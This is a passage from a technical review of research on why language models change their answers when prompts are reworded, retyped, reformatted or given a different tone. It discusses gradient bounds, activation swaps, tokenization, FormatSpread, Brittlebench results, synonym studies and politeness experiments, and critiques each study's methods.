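The margin explains which answers are easy to flip, but not why rephrasing a question without changing its meaning should move the logits. Liu and Chu approach this mathematically. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers that represent a token into a new list, the token's internal state. The final layer's state at the last token of the prompt determines the logits for the next token. At any given layer, two wordings of a question produce different states, $h_0$ and $h_1$.

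Liu and Chu treat all the layers after that point as one function, which takes the state and returns the log probability of the correct answer, $y$. Over a short distance, a smooth function is almost a straight line, so its change is roughly its slope times the distance moved. This is a first-order Taylor expansion. For a state made up of many numbers, the slope is a list called the gradient, written $\nabla$, and the approximation is

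$$\log P(y\mid h_1)-\log P(y\mid h_0)\approx\nabla\log P(y\mid h_0)\cdot(h_1-h_0)$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that such a product can never exceed the length of the first list times the length of the second. That gives an upper bound on the estimated change:

$$\left|\log P(y\mid h_1)-\log P(y\mid h_0)\right|\lesssim\lVert\nabla\log P(y\mid h_0)\rVert\times\lVert h_1-h_0\rVert$$

If either the gradient or the distance between the two states were close to 0, the model would give the correct answer almost the same probability under both wordings. Liu and Chu measured both quantities in eleven models, using 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose across the layers, as it did in the other ten models. By contrast,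 an image classifier they trained moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to rephrasing because the models don't cluster prompts with the same meaning.

The bound does not fully support this conclusion, because a high bound allows a large change in the answer but does not show that one occurs. Suppose the state consists of two numbers and the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5. One rewording moves the state by (3, 4) and another by (4, −3). Both move it a distance of 5, so the bound is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 in both cases. The estimated change in the answer is 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5 for the first rewording but 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 for the second. A rewording changes the answer only if it moves the state in a direction that the answer depends on.

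The growth across layers is also hard to interpret. The actual difference between the two final log probabilities is the same whichever layer the calculation starts from, so a rising bound means only that the bound is getting looser. The distance between the states may grow simply because the numbers in them get larger. If both states become ten times as long and keep their directions, they end up ten times as far apart. In the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled all states to a length of 1, which limits the distance to 2. The language models' distance of 70 must therefore come from unscaled states, so the two trends are not directly comparable. This objection applies less to the bound, because a change of scale that enlarges the distance shrinks the gradient by the same factor. But the straight-line approximation behind the bound holds only over short distances, and 70 has not been shown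 to be short.

The models are another limitation, since the largest has only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and some belong to the GPT-2 family from 2019. Still, the bound correlates with PromptSensiScore within each family, which suggests that the bound captures something about how sensitive a model is.

### Swapping internal states

In a stronger part of their work, Liu and Chu forced the distance between two wordings' internal states to zero. They ran a model on one wording and saved its internal state at a chosen layer. Then they ran it on another wording, replaced the state at that layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer differed between wordings by 2.49 on average without the swap, a factor of about 12 in probability. Swapping a quarter of the way through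 the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The same pattern appeared in all eleven models on all four multiple-choice datasets.

Unlike the bound alone, this intervention supports the claim that the difference between the states at that layer causes much of the difference in the answer. Part of the result was guaranteed, because if two runs had identical states at every token in some layer, all later layers would calculate the same thing and the outputs would match exactly. The remaining differences presumably came from earlier tokens in the prompt, whose states the swap left unchanged and which later layers could still read. A later swap leaves fewer layers to read them. The experiment helps show where the effect of wording passes through the model, but not why the states differ or whether training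 a model to bring them together would leave its answers correct.

Liu and Chu also fitted a regression to find out what the logits depend on. In all but the two smallest GPT-2 models, the template around the question, such as "Please answer the following question", explained more of the variation than the question itself. However, a template that raises the logits of A, B, C and D by the same amount does not change which of them is highest. Some of the twelve templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option without asking for a letter, so a model might reasonably continue those with a word such as "The". Part of the template effect therefore reflects the format of the answer.

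Individual answers change largely because a template suits some questions and not others. Sadrieh (2026) found in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that this interaction between template and question accounts for 54% of the variability on individual examples, averaged over the tasks. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. Choosing a good template may therefore improve average performance without guaranteeing a better answer to any particular question.

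### Tracing a change of opinion

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, used swaps of the same kind to trace changes in political opinions. They asked four open models to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements from voting advice websites on a scale from 1 to 7. Some rewrites changed only the grammar, for example from "Cities should ban cars" to "It is cars that cities should ban" or "What cities should ban is cars". Others reversed the meaning by adding "not" or using an opposite, so a consistent model should change sides.

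Each answer was sampled 30 times to separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation. In Gemma-3-4B, rewrites that kept the meaning typically moved the rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, while repeated runs of one prompt differed by 0.2 to 0.4. Chance therefore does not explain the effect of grammar.

To find where in the model the effect arises, Huang and colleagues saved the model's internal states as it processed the original statement. They then inserted these states one at a time as the model processed the rewritten statement, always at the last token of the prompt, and calculated how much of the gap between the two sets of answers closed. Inserting the complete output of a middle or later layer closed the gap most. Inserting only the output of a layer's attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, or its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, worked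 much less well. In the larger models, inserting only one part mostly pushed the answer towards neutral. The pattern was similar whether the rewrite preserved or reversed the meaning, which suggests that different kinds of rewording affect the answer through the same later stages.

The caveat about late swaps applies here too. The last state before the answer contains everything the model needs to produce it, so replacing that state will always restore the original answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they found where a swap is enough to restore the opinion, not where the change begins. The evidence for harmless rewrites also comes from only two models, each with 4 billion parameters, because those rewrites caused too few flips in the larger models to trace.

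Finding where a rephrasing starts to change a model's answer is hard. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, 8 or 10 depending on which of five phrasings introduced a counting task whose right answer was 10. The researchers read off the number that the model's internal state favoured as it entered layer 26. That number was 10 for both the original phrasing and a "how many" phrasing, yet the model answered 14 to the first and 10 to the second. The number alone therefore does not explain why the answers differed.

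Mishra and colleagues intervened more precisely, but they tested irrelevant details rather than rewording. They switched off four attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part, in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B. On 20 physics problems with a misleading extra number, this on average more than cancelled the loss of confidence. Random disturbances of the same size had almost no effect. It is unknown whether so few components are responsible for reactions to synonyms or politeness.

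### Tokenization

A misspelling such as "protien" changes both the letters and the way the tokenizer divides them. To isolate the effect of the division, researchers can keep the text the same and split it into different tokens, such as entering "cat" as one token or as "c" and "at". Any change in the answer must then come from the division, so such tests provide some of the cleanest causal evidence on prompt sensitivity.

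In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly changed how entire prompts from 20 mostly English benchmarks were split into tokens. Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its original performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. Splitting the text into single characters reduced performance further, but the models still kept between 62% and 91%. Tokenization therefore affects answers, but models can handle divisions they never saw in training.

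This ability comes from instruction tuning. Before tuning, models responded to the subject of unusually divided text but continued it as if it were full of spelling mistakes, producing words such as "haviin". After tuning, they answered in normal English. A different division can even improve accuracy. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, the model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

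The effect is larger in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages. Performance fell by about 24% of its original level in Llama 3.1 8B, 11% in Qwen3-8B and 10% in Gemma-3-12B. It fell more in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. This is a correlation, since such languages also tend to be rarer in the training data, which could itself make a model less robust.

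These experiments change how nearly every word is split into tokens, whereas a typo affects only one word, so a single typo should usually do less damage through tokenization alone. But a typo also replaces a familiar word with letters that may suggest something else. Yu and colleagues compared misspelling words with deleting them. Across all the questions, the correct answer had a larger lead with the misspelled words than without them, so the models evidently still got some information from them. But where misspellings had turned right answers wrong in the two smaller Gemma models, deleting the words would have been better. Selecting cases where the misspelling had already done harm favours that result, but the result is consistent with fragments sometimes misleading a model rather than only depriving it of information.

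Liu and Chu's measurements fit this too. Typos usually moved the internal states furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases, which leave most of the tokens unchanged.

### Familiar words and familiar sentences

Even an ordinary synonym can change a model's answer. One likely reason is that models learn in training how often words occur, which gives common expressions an advantage over rare ones. This matters most in multiple-choice tests that compare the probability of each option's text. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested several wordings of each option and examined the questions on which the model's choice then changed. The model had originally chosen some correct answers partly because they were short and common, such as "mutualism" over "parasite-host", and had rejected others because their wording was unnatural. Length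 was not the whole explanation, since in about a quarter of the English cases where a right answer became wrong, the winning option was at least as long as the best version of the correct one.

Similar patterns hold for whole prompts. As Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, recount, Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that models reasoned better about numbers when the training data contained more text like the prompt. A year later, Gonen and colleagues found that models did worse on prompts with higher perplexity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$, it is

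$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10.

Haller and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar wording also disturbs what a model represents as true. They trained small classifiers (probes) to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's internal states. On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of at least 0.96. They then added typos and stray punctuation or rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. The higher the perplexity of the altered statements, the worse the probes separated true from false. The decline appeared in all four model families and on all four datasets, and it was just as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in the original wording.

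A probe trained on normal sentences might fail on altered ones because it had learned some quirk of the normal wording, even though the information about truth was still there. Haller and colleagues ruled out this explanation by training new probes on the altered statements. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) did not retrain its method for recognizing honest responses, which was nearly perfect on the original questions but fell to an AUC between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. This drop is a reason to doubt such a probe as a lie detector, but it is weaker evidence that the model itself had lost the information.

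The evidence on familiarity is correlational. Researchers changed the text, but nobody changed how familiar the same text was to the model. Heavy typos raise perplexity and also remove information, and either could make a probe less accurate. Rare words tend to be longer, split into more tokens and occur in harder questions. A probe may also detect information that the model never uses for its answers.

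Some of Haller and colleagues' results do not fit a simple explanation based on familiarity. Translating statements into French or Spanish hardly raised their perplexity but made true statements much harder to separate from false ones. Results were not reliably steadier on topics with familiar wording, and on US history, for example, they deteriorated sharply. To test the explanation directly, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on text that expresses certain facts in many ways and the other on text that repeats them in a single wording, then ask both the same rephrased questions.

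## Typos, layout, synonyms and paraphrases

Layout is the easiest harmless change to study, because it can leave every word in place. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread to measure its effect. In one of their tasks, LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, had to sort short passages by whether they involved a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. The model got 4% right when the prompt used the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 83% right without the two colons. Guessing would give about 25% if the four categories were equally common, so the colons seem to have made the model favour wrong categories.

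### How FormatSpread finds the best and worst layout

FormatSpread assembles layouts from a few rules. Each part of a prompt has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and the text. The rules can change the separator, the label's capitalization, the spacing between parts and the numbering of options, so that "(A)" becomes "[A]" or "(I)". They never change the words of the label. Sclar and colleagues chose values that are common in prompts written by people, so an ordinary user might pick any of the layouts.

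A full test of 320 layouts on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 runs for each task. FormatSpread avoids most of them with Thompson sampling, a method for finding the best of several options whose quality is unknown. Suppose the model has so far answered $S_i$ of $N_i$ questions correctly under layout $i$. In each round, the program draws a plausible accuracy for every layout from a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that narrows as evidence builds up:

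$$\theta_i\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha_i+S_i,\ \beta_i+N_i-S_i)$$

The numbers $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ express what the researchers expected beforehand. The program tries the layout with the highest draw on a new batch of questions, updates the counts and starts the next round. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, and the model has got 15 of 20 questions right under one layout and 12 of 20 under another, the weaker layout still gets the higher draw about one time in six. Most of the runs therefore go to the stronger layout, but a layout that did badly at first by chance can still be tried again. After half the runs, the program searches for the worst layout in the same way. With 51,200 runs per task, this method estimated the spread to within 1 percentage point, compared with 4 points when the runs were divided equally among the layouts.

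With 320 layouts and 40,000 runs per task, the median spread over 53 tasks was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5. On a quarter of the tasks, the spread was at least 29.2 points for LLaMA and 14.8 for GPT-3.5. The two models' figures are not directly comparable because Sclar and colleagues scored them differently. For LLaMA, they checked which permitted answer had the highest probability. OpenAI did not release full probabilities for GPT-3.5, so they compared the start of its written answer with the correct one. Written answers generally produced larger spreads in their other tests, so GPT-3.5's advantage was probably greater than these medians suggest.

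Sclar and colleagues found no layout that was good in general. A layout that worked well with one model often did badly with another. Developers also could not count on improving a layout step by step. When the researchers made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce. All of these tests used classification tasks and models from 2023 or earlier.

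### Brittlebench: four kinds of change

Romanou and colleagues tested newer models on many more kinds of edit. The October 2026 version of their study sorts the edits into four groups:

- Word-level noise: typos, deleted function words such as "of", merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of extra spaces.
- Padding: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt.
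- Additions: a persona, an emotional sentence or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrases: rewrites by GPT-4o that change the words, change the grammar or follow no particular rule.

The study uses eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, GPQA, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematical word problems) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). The other two, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), require a written solution, and only two open models were tested on them. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the table shows how many percentage points the score fell under the most harmful edit in each group. These results are for prompts without worked examples.

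| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

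Each loss is an average over the six benchmarks. The first two rows cover Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced with newer models.

Word-level noise looks worse than paraphrasing when only the worst edit in each group is reported, partly because the noise group has six edits and the paraphrase group has three. Across all the edits in each group, Claude loses an average of 3.2 points from noise and 0.1 from paraphrases, so the difference is real for that model. GPT-5 loses an average of 5.5 and 5.0 points, which is almost no difference.

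GPT-5's score also fell by oddly similar amounts, between 3.5 and 4.1 points, when the edit merged words, split words, put spaces around punctuation, added a persona or added an emotional sentence. No kind of padding lowered it by more than 0.8 points. Since the five edits are so different, the cause may be something the runs had in common rather than the edits themselves. Running the original questions again alongside the altered ones would have tested this. The loss also varied greatly between benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points for GPT-5's worst paraphrase.

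Claude's loss of 6.5 points comes from the runs of extra spaces. After each character, the program had a 10% chance of inserting one to ten spaces, so a 200-character question would contain about 20 gaps, many of them inside words. Few people type like that. The heavy typos lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points, and spaces around punctuation, which occur in everyday messages, lowered it by 0.2. In a separate test, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B fell fairly steadily as the number of typos rose. One or two typos in a message should therefore do much less harm than the heavy typos in the table.

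Padding did the most damage to small open models. Five quotation marks on each side of the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model may often have failed to give a letter that the scoring program could read. Paraphrases raised the model's accuracy by 2 to 3 points. In smaller tests, models from the Gemma, Mistral and Phi families also lost accuracy with word-level noise, and lost more with padding.

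### Combined edits and written solutions

Real messages can contain several kinds of noise at once. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU questions altered by pairs of edits. Accuracy fell by up to about 45 points, far more than with any single edit, and one edit rarely offset the effect of another. The order also mattered, because the second edit acts on text that the first has already changed. For example, splitting words and then adding typos produces different text from adding typos first.

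On HumanEval, word-level noise cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the noise into their programs, writing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. The logic was often still correct. A HumanEval prompt contains the beginning of a program for the model to continue, and a stray space inside a name is an error in code. These edits are therefore not harmless, and we can learn little from the drop in scores about how models handle badly typed questions.

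The results on GSM8K are more informative because the solutions are in ordinary language. Padding cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5% but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 53.8% to 49.2%. Additions to the prompt lowered Qwen's score by 11 points and raised Llama's by 12. Two models are too few to tell whether Llama's steadiness comes from its training or from the way each model writes its final answer.

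### How much reasoning helps

Romanou and colleagues tested whether reasoning protects against noise by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to answer with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used the six multiple-choice benchmarks and three of the most harmful edits: typos, deleted function words and runs of extra spaces. Reasoning corrected 4.1% of the answers and changed 1.7% from right to wrong. The edits lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%).

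The difference of 0.41 points is statistically significant, but the edits increased errors by nearly the same proportion with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the error rate rose from 8.0% to 10.8%, an increase of 35%. With reasoning, it rose from 7.0% to 9.4%, an increase of 34%. Reasoning made the model more accurate on both clean and noisy questions.

Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the noise does not damage the reasoning itself. GPT-5 graded the quality of Claude's reasoning from 0 to 100, and the grades averaged just over 2 points lower on the altered questions. Reasoning that led to correct answers also tended to get higher grades. But GPT-5 saw the correct answer while grading. It was told to ignore whether Claude was right, but it may still have graded reasoning more generously when that reasoning led to the right option, so the link between quality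 and accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Brittleness scores and the order of models

The brittleness score is the share of the variance in right and wrong answers that arises within questions. It was roughly half for most of the open models and lower, but still above a quarter, for the commercial models. Larger models did not reliably have lower scores than smaller ones. Harsher edits would raise every model's score, so the scores can rank these models on these edits but are not fixed properties of the models.

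Wording accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while difficulty was the larger factor on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, arguing that once many models have about the same knowledge, the remaining differences between them come from how well they handle noise. That explanation fits ARC badly, because its school science questions are easy for current models, yet difficulty was the larger factor there too. Another explanation for GPQA is that models have low confidence in their answers to its graduate-level questions, so rewording easily changes those answers.

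A single edit on a single benchmark changed the order of the six open models 63% of the time, counting even a swap between two neighbours. Rank correlation measures how much the order changed. It is 1 when two orders are identical and 0.94 when two neighbours among six models have swapped. With no worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, but 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Most of the serious reordering thus came from padding, which hurts some models much more than others. Sclar and colleagues had also seen reversals in older models. When LLaMA-2-70B and LLaMA-2-13B differed by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would reverse their order, also by at least 2 points.

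### Synonyms and grammar

In Brittlebench, changing the words or grammar of a question did little harm to most models. In February 2026, Kostić and colleagues reached a different result with 23 models that had between 0.3 billion and 235 billion parameters. To change the vocabulary, they had Llama 3.3 70B replace words with synonyms. To change the grammar, they used a parsing program to identify the parts of each sentence, then had Llama apply one suitable transformation, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. They tested all the models at temperature 0 without worked examples.

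Synonyms lowered MMLU scores by an average of 7.7 percentage points, and changes in grammar lowered them by 1.6. The gap between the two was smaller on SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a Wikipedia passage. Synonyms lowered the F1 score there by 3.4 points, and changes in grammar lowered it by 2.7. On AMEGA, a set of clinical cases marked out of 50, scores fell by 1.3 marks with synonyms and 0.5 with changes in grammar. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an understanding of grammar.

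The two treatments differed in strength, however. Synonyms replaced words throughout the item, including the answer options, while the grammatical changes affected only the main clause, and only in sentences that met certain conditions. In the published example, the grammatical changes left the options untouched. A fairer comparison would have both treatments alter the same amount of text.

Larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, and Kostić and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models can be less robust. But a small model that scores near chance has little room to fall. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7%, about what guessing would give, and lost 0.9 points. Among models that scored well above chance, the proportional loss was similar: 12% for Llama 3.2 3B, which fell from 58.0% to 51.0%, and 11% for GPT-OSS-120B, which fell from 86.1% to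 76.4%. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less.

Synonyms barely changed the order of the 23 models on MMLU. The rank correlation of 0.98 means that they reversed only about three of the 253 possible pairs of models. Grammatical changes on SQuAD reversed about 16. Brittlebench's figure of 63% is higher partly because a single swapped pair would count as a changed order there. The scores of the 23 models also ranged from 13% to 86%, so most pairs were too far apart to swap easily.

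### Why paraphrase looks harmless in one study and costly in another

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. Its MMLU score fell 9.3 points when Kostić and colleagues replaced words with synonyms. When Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o change the words, its score fell only 0.8 points across six benchmarks, including MMLU. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the questions or the scoring.

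A likely cause is how much freedom the rewriter had. Free paraphrasing may simplify a question, whereas a model told to find synonyms has to replace words that were often already the usual ones. In Kostić and colleagues' example, "Goal-setting" becomes "Objective-establishing" and "Homeostatic regulation" becomes "Equilibrium regulation". The new terms are rarer, and a reader who knew the originals might not recognise them.

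Changing the answer options, as in the "Ladder of necessities" item, probably matters even more. The SQuAD results support this: Kostić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the correct answer in the passage untouched, and synonyms did only slightly more harm than grammar changes. The test isn't clean, because finding an answer in a text is also easier than recalling it. On MMLU, most of the stronger models lost between 8 and 10 points, regardless of which company had trained them. This is also consistent with flawed rewording, because if the synonyms had made some questions unclear or unanswerable, every capable model would lose roughly the same amount. A shared difficulty with rare words could produce the same pattern, so people would need to check the reworded questions to tell which explanation is right.

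*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* isolates the effect of how the answer options are worded. The researchers replaced the correct option with the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability, and left the wrong options unchanged. Accuracy on the easier part of ARC rose by about 8% for a model with 1 billion parameters and by about 14% for models with 3 and 8 billion. Some gain was inevitable because only the right answer was given a more favourable wording, but the size of the gain still shows how strongly the wording of an option can affect this kind of test.

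Free paraphrasing can also lower accuracy. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with 7 billion parameters lost between 6 and 10 points on paraphrased ARC questions, with the largest loss on the easier questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models did worse on paraphrases than on the originals across its benchmarks. One possible reason is that the models may have seen the original questions during training. More models tended to lose accuracy on older benchmarks, which have had more time to end up in training data, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

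### Rewording the instruction

Developers often write one instruction and use it for thousands of texts, so its wording can affect all of them. In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) reworded only the instruction. They tested five open models on 120 tasks, from sentiment analysis to summarizing. A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the purpose rewrote each instruction in 26 ways, which the researchers sorted into six groups, including vocabulary, grammar and word forms.

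The typical effect was small, with a median gain of 1.16% and a median loss of 0.87%. Wahle and colleagues calculated the gains from paraphrases that beat the original and the losses from those that did worse, so these figures do not show that rewording helps on balance. Vocabulary and grammar changes had almost the same median gain, 1.26% and 1.19%, whereas Kostić and colleagues found a large difference between them on MMLU. An instruction such as "label the emotion of this post" rarely depends on one technical term, which may be why new vocabulary does less harm there.

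Paraphrasing can have a large effect on a particular model and task even when the median effect is small. On summarizing tasks, changing word forms in the instruction, such as replacing "should" with "must", improved the results of the 104-billion-parameter model Command R+ by 23.6% but worsened those of Llama 3 8B by 16.4%. Wahle and colleagues found no evidence that the better paraphrases were closer to text in a large sample of web data, or that the length or complexity of an instruction affected the results.

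Some of the gains in this study came from paraphrases that gave the model more information. One successful paraphrase replaced "Determine how people feel about this text" with an instruction to decide whether the sentiment was positive, negative or neutral. The new version specifies the allowed answers, so it is more than a harmless rephrasing.

An instruction can also specify the format of the answer, and a paraphrase can then cause a failure even though the model understands the task. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a format that programs can read, with the category, a short quotation and a list of three key phrases. They worded the instruction in four ways and ran each version three times.

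Seven of the eight models chose the same category under a paraphrase as under the original instruction at least 83% of the time, and usually more than 90%. The format was much less stable. Qwen2.5 7B produced readable JSON in 99% of its replies to the original instruction and 98% of its replies to one paraphrase, but in only 31% of its replies to each of the other two. Random variation between runs does not explain the drop, because under the original instruction 98% of the items got readable JSON in all three runs.

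The instructions were less equivalent than Maiti and Chowdhury intended, though. The original and the successful paraphrase both require the key phrases to be "a list", while the two that failed require three phrases without using that word. In the example the researchers print, Qwen leaves out the square brackets that mark a list in JSON, which is a reasonable response to an instruction that no longer mentions one. Llama 3 8B does not fit this explanation. It produced readable JSON 96% of the time with one of the instructions that omit "list", but only 28% of the time with the paraphrase that includes it. The researchers also cut off every reply after 150 tokens, so a wordy introduction could have left the JSON incomplete. The study supports the conclusion that a correct category does not guarantee a usable reply, but it cannot show how often an equivalent instruction would break the format.

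### Comparing the kinds of change directly

In *The Wording Effect*, a 2026 study from IBM, Thakur, An and colleagues ranked 32 kinds of rewording by how often each one turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They tested eight open models on GSM8K, MMLU and a set of harder mathematics problems. Adding white space did the least damage, making 11.7% of correct answers wrong. Retelling the problem as a story did this to 27.9%, writing it like a computer program to 41.2%, and dividing it into a series of smaller questions to 48.9%. The models failed at different rates, but the ranking of changes was largely similar across them, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models.

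These percentages are much higher than the losses in Brittlebench, partly because they count broken answers without subtracting repaired ones. The program-like version also repaired 21.6% of the wrong answers, more than any other change. The percentages also include measurement noise, because each model answered each version only once and another language model marked the answers. When Thakur and colleagues used a different model to check the rewordings and mark the answers, the share of problems with at least one broken answer fell from 45.9% to 36.2%. Some of the 11.7% for white space may therefore be noise.

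The changes at the top of the ranking are the ones most likely to alter the problem. In the study's opening example, the task is to find the total thickness of some books from given measurements. The rewording turns this into a string of questions about how thick the books are, and Phi-4, a Microsoft model, replies that it does not have enough information. The study prints only part of the rewording, and the measurements are not in that part. If the full rewording also omits them, Phi-4 was right. Some other changes on the list, such as removing content or adding ambiguity, are hard to call harmless. The study used a language model, with no human review, to check that every rewording kept the same answer.

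The change in length is a rough measure of how much a rewording alters a problem. Rewording turned correct answers into wrong ones least often, 19.6% of the time, when the length stayed about the same. The rate rose to 28.9% for shorter versions and 34.7% for versions more than twice as long. This is evidence against the idea that rewording matters only because it makes problems simpler. We would also expect this pattern if heavier rewriting more often lost or added something important.

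A single paraphrase is a poor test of whether an answer is stable. When Thakur and colleagues used all their versions of each problem, the answer flipped at least once on 67.2% of the problems. One version chosen at random revealed 30% of those unstable problems, and five revealed 74%.

How much a change affects accuracy depends on the type of question as well as the type of change. In *LANTERN* (2026), typos had no clear effect on GPQA scores. On MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories, they lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 9.8%, while two weaker models improved slightly. The average effect of typos across several benchmarks may therefore be a poor predictor of their effect in a particular use.

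## Politeness, rudeness and emotional tone

Adding "please" or an insult before a question changes its tone but not its meaning. Researchers have reported evidence that politeness improves language models' answers, and also evidence that rudeness does.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, compared eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. They concluded that impolite prompts often made models perform worse, but very polite ones did not guarantee better results. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B made more mistakes on multiple-choice questions under the rudest prompt, which called the model a scumbag. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, point out that the other seven levels differed little. At those levels, GPT-3.5 scored 57.1% to 60.0% and Llama 49.0% to 55.3%, with no steady rise as the prompts became more polite. GPT-4 did slightly better at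 the rudest level (76.5%) than at the politest (75.8%). Its worst and best scores, 73.9% and 79.1%, came from neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale, so the exact words probably mattered more than how polite they were.

### A gap of two questions

Dobariya and Kumar, by contrast, found that GPT-4o answered more accurately when the questions were ruder. They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history in five tones and put each version to the model ten times. The very polite versions began with sentences such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the very rude ones with sentences such as "Hey gofer, figure this out." Accuracy rose at every step from very polite (80.8%) to very rude (84.8%). The difference in accuracy was statistically significant for eight of the ten pairs of tones.

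A gap of 4 points on a 50-question test is a difference of two questions. The researchers ran the test again in February 2026, and *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), a longer paper with the same short title, reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.4 points. The table shows GPT-4o's results on this test and two larger ones described below.

| GPT-4o | Questions | Very polite | Very rude | Gain from rudeness |
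|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test, 2025 | 50 | 80.8% | 84.8% | +4.0 |
| Repeat, February 2026 | 50 | 82.2% | 82.6% | +0.4 |
| Larger test, letter only | 570 | 81.0% | 81.2% | +0.2 |
| Larger test, with reasoning | 570 | 88.5% | 88.2% | −0.3 |

The neutral versions, which had no prefix, scored 1.4 points higher than the very polite ones in 2025 (p = 0.002) but 1.8 points lower in 2026 (p = 0.023). The same design had produced statistically significant results in opposite directions. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o or its servers in between, but either way, the ten runs in 2025 did not predict the results of the ten in 2026.

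The first test had other weaknesses. ChatGPT's research feature generated both the questions and the answer key, so the key may contain errors. The researchers also wanted questions that often needed several steps of reasoning, but they told the model to reply with only a letter and not to explain.

### Why ten runs are not ten samples

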